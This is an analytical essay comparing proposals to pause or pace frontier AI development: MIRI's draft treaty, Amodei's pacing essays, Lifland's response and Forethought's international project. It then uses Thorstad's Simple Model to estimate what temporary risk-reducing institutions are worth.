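*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow the development of more capable models that stay under the compute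 limit.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Researchers who work on alignment have a record, years long, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls are in place against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
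- A single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and world leaders might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

They assume the hazard path in which the dangerous step becomes safer with time. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. On the illustrative figures above, five years would reduce a 10% risk to 7.7%, and halving it would take nearly 14 years. Under the last two conditions, some control would continue after the ban was lifted, because someone would still have to run the global project and police misuse. Some of the institutions around the temporary halt might therefore be permanent.

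The draft treaty's legal form is closer to that of a permanent institution. The treaty is "of unlimited duration", and its article on duration names no condition for ending. A conference would review it every three years. Only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. The agreement therefore continues by default, which is safer when reviews are frequent.

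Any member could leave, however, by giving twelve months' notice that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also give the example of the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. If the United States and China each had a 1% chance a year of leaving the AI agreement, there would be a 37% chance that both were still members after fifty years.

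How long a halt can last also depends on which countries it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. In May 2026 MIRI's *Summary* described the agreement as breathing room to strengthen global coordination, make critical infrastructure more resilient, and work out how to design superhuman AI safely. The design work would do most to lower the risk of building superhuman AI, while resilient infrastructure would lower the hazard from misuse whether or not anyone builds it.

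Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for far less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among democracies, then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He doesn't propose to halt training, and he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. If he is right, how much a year of delay improves safety depends on when it happens.

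That argument also counts against a long halt. If researchers can learn only from more capable systems, freezing capability slows the search for a solution. Long-run survival depends on the ratio of the yearly chance of a solution to the yearly chance of catastrophe, so an institution that cuts the hazard tenfold can slow the search by up to tenfold without lowering the odds of survival. If it cut the yearly chance of a solution fivefold, to 0.4%, long-run survival would be 80%, still better than 67% with no institution. But the average wait for a solution would be 250 years, and any treaty would be hard to sustain for that long.

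In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. He considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". This resembles the time of perils hypothesis, with a dangerous period of years rather than centuries.

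Amodei's request makes sense only if safety research moves quickly. Research would have to cut the risk of a dangerous step by 29% a year to halve it in two years, and by 68% a year to reduce it tenfold. At the 5% annual rate used above, two years of research would lower a 10% risk only to 9%. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and it might rise sharply if AI systems do much of the research.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international. He would pause research on AI development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal, with MIRI's agreement as one candidate. If China were determined to race regardless,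 he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

Lifland also estimated how much time one of Amodei's measures would gain. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that an agency be able to lengthen the wait. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland's model gives a median delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These estimates are very uncertain. The waiting period is one of five elements in Amodei's plan, and by itself it would gain a fraction of the year or two he asked for.

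Amodei also thinks his slowdown must not last long enough for China to overtake the United States and its allies, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. Amodei's answer would help show how far he favors a short delay because of rivalry, and how far because he expects the danger to be manageable soon.

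Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, proposes building AGI through a joint project instead of halting development. A group of democracies led by the United States would own the project, on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat, and members would agree not to train frontier systems outside it. The author wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly so that it can slow down while AI is rapidly improving itself, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

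The draft treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a definitive one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The organisation could continue after the interim rules ended, and the permanent rules could be stricter or looser. The original Intelsat similarly moved from interim agreements in 1964 to definitive ones in 1973.

The draft doesn't specify what happens if members fail to agree in time. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any replacement it disliked. The deadline is most useful if the danger is concentrated around the arrival of AGI, because members would then negotiate after seeing how the dangerous period had gone. If AGI arrived after 2045, they would have to write the permanent rules before it did.

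The table sets these proposals beside the Baruch Plan of 1946.

| Proposal | When it would end | Hazard path it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | After a year or two of delay | A short dangerous period in which research quickly makes AI safer |
| Forethought | Interim rules end five years after AGI or in 2045 | A burst of risk around the arrival of AGI |
| Lifland | After many years, once people know how to build AI safely | A dangerous step that becomes safer slowly |
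| Scher and colleagues | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades | A dangerous step that becomes safer slowly, with a risk of secret projects meanwhile |
| Baruch Plan | Never | A danger that returns whenever control lapses |

Most of the disagreement about AI is over how quickly people can make one step safe. If the people behind the AI proposals agreed on that rate, they would probably agree much more closely on how long to wait.

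### What the protection is worth

Thorstad's simplest model, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, can price a temporary institution in centuries of human life. He takes it from Ord and calls it the Simple Model in *High risk, low reward*. People get through the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the future is worth

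v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...] = v(1 − r)/r

At Ord's one in six, that is (5/6)/(1/6), or 5 centuries.

Suppose an institution halves the risk for this century only, from 1/6 to 1/12. If people survive the century, they will have lived through one century and can expect 5 more, because in this model every century starts with the same prospects. Surviving this century is therefore worth 6 centuries. The institution raises the chance of survival by 1/12, so it adds 6 × 1/12, or half a century, to the expected future.

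This result does not depend on the size of the risk. A future worth v/r depends on surviving the century, and cutting the century's risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future.

If the institution halves the risk in every century for ever, the future is worth (11/12)/(1/12), or 11 centuries, a gain of 6.

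The figures are very different if the danger will drop after this century regardless of what anyone does. If the later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, the future beyond this century is worth 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999 centuries. Counting this century, 10,000 centuries depend on getting through it, so halving its risk gains 10,000 × 1/12, or about 833 centuries.

| What happens to the risk after this century | Gain from halving it for 1 century | For 10 centuries | For ever |
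|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at one in six | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| It falls to 1 in 10,000 | 833 | 837 | 10,000 |

Temporary protection is worth most where the danger would decline anyway, because the people it saves have a long future ahead of them. Nine more centuries of enforcement multiply the gain by seven in the first row but add only about 4 centuries to it in the second, because by then little risk is left to halve.

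The last column is twelve times the first in both rows, but this favours permanence less clearly when the risk is 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would last about a million years on average, and the institution would have to keep halving a tiny risk for all that time to gain the full 10,000 centuries.

The gain also shrinks quickly the longer the safe period takes to arrive. If the risk stays at one in six for two centuries before it falls, halving it in the first century gains 694. The gain drops to 162 if the risk stays there for ten centuries, and to 0.6 if it stays there for fifty, almost the same as if the risk never fell. With a fifty-century wait, humanity would probably not survive until the safe period, with or without the institution.

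Thorstad finds the same pattern with a risk of 20% and a cut of one tenth. At one point he puts the gain at 160 centuries for a two-century dangerous period and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16 centuries for that case and 160 for a later risk of 0.01%.

### Where the model could mislead

The model gives every century the same value, although later centuries might hold more people with better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the gain from halving one century's risk at a constant one in six rises from 0.5 to 3. If it grows with the square of time, the gain rises to 33. That is still far less than 833, so how the risk changes over time matters more than this much growth.

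Centuries are also too coarse a unit for institutions that may last only a few years. Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, uses years instead and lets the effect last for any length of time. One example is a bill to restrict AI compute that a new government repeals after five years. In the report's worked case, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century, then 0.01%, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of life at the present level. As a rough check, multiplying the reduction in cumulative hazard (about 0.0056) by the expected length of the future (about 5,117 years) gives 28.5.

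He also calculated that extending the effect from 50 years to 500 raises its value about 6.4-fold if the risk is constant, but only about 2.3-fold under the time of perils hypothesis. He suspects that few interventions have large effects for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change. An effect may also be short because somebody else would have done the same thing a little later. If governments would have created the same institution five years later, its founders can claim credit for only five years of protection, however long it lasts.

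Thorstad's formula leaves out what people would give up for the protection. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would forgo useful AI, and Amodei argues against pausing partly because of the benefits he expects, including cures for most major diseases. But the losses would have to be very large to change the result. Even in the least favourable case, where the risk stays at one in six per century, an institution that halves the risk for one century is worth having unless people lose more than about 55% of that century's value. If the risk is about to fall, no loss confined to one century could outweigh the gain. Losses that continue beyond that century could outweigh it, and a halt that led to lasting tyranny could destroy much of the future's value.

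The model also assumes that risk will fall, although an institution might help to cause that fall. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and that otherwise it stays at one in six. Halving this century's risk then adds about 417 centuries to humanity's expected future. Raising the chance of the later fall from 50% to 55% instead adds almost the same amount. An institution that halves the risk for a century but has no lasting effect is therefore worth about as much as a research programme that makes lasting safety slightly more likely. An institution that did both would add about 875 centuries, somewhat more than the sum of the two gains, because humanity would be more likely to survive to reach the safer period.
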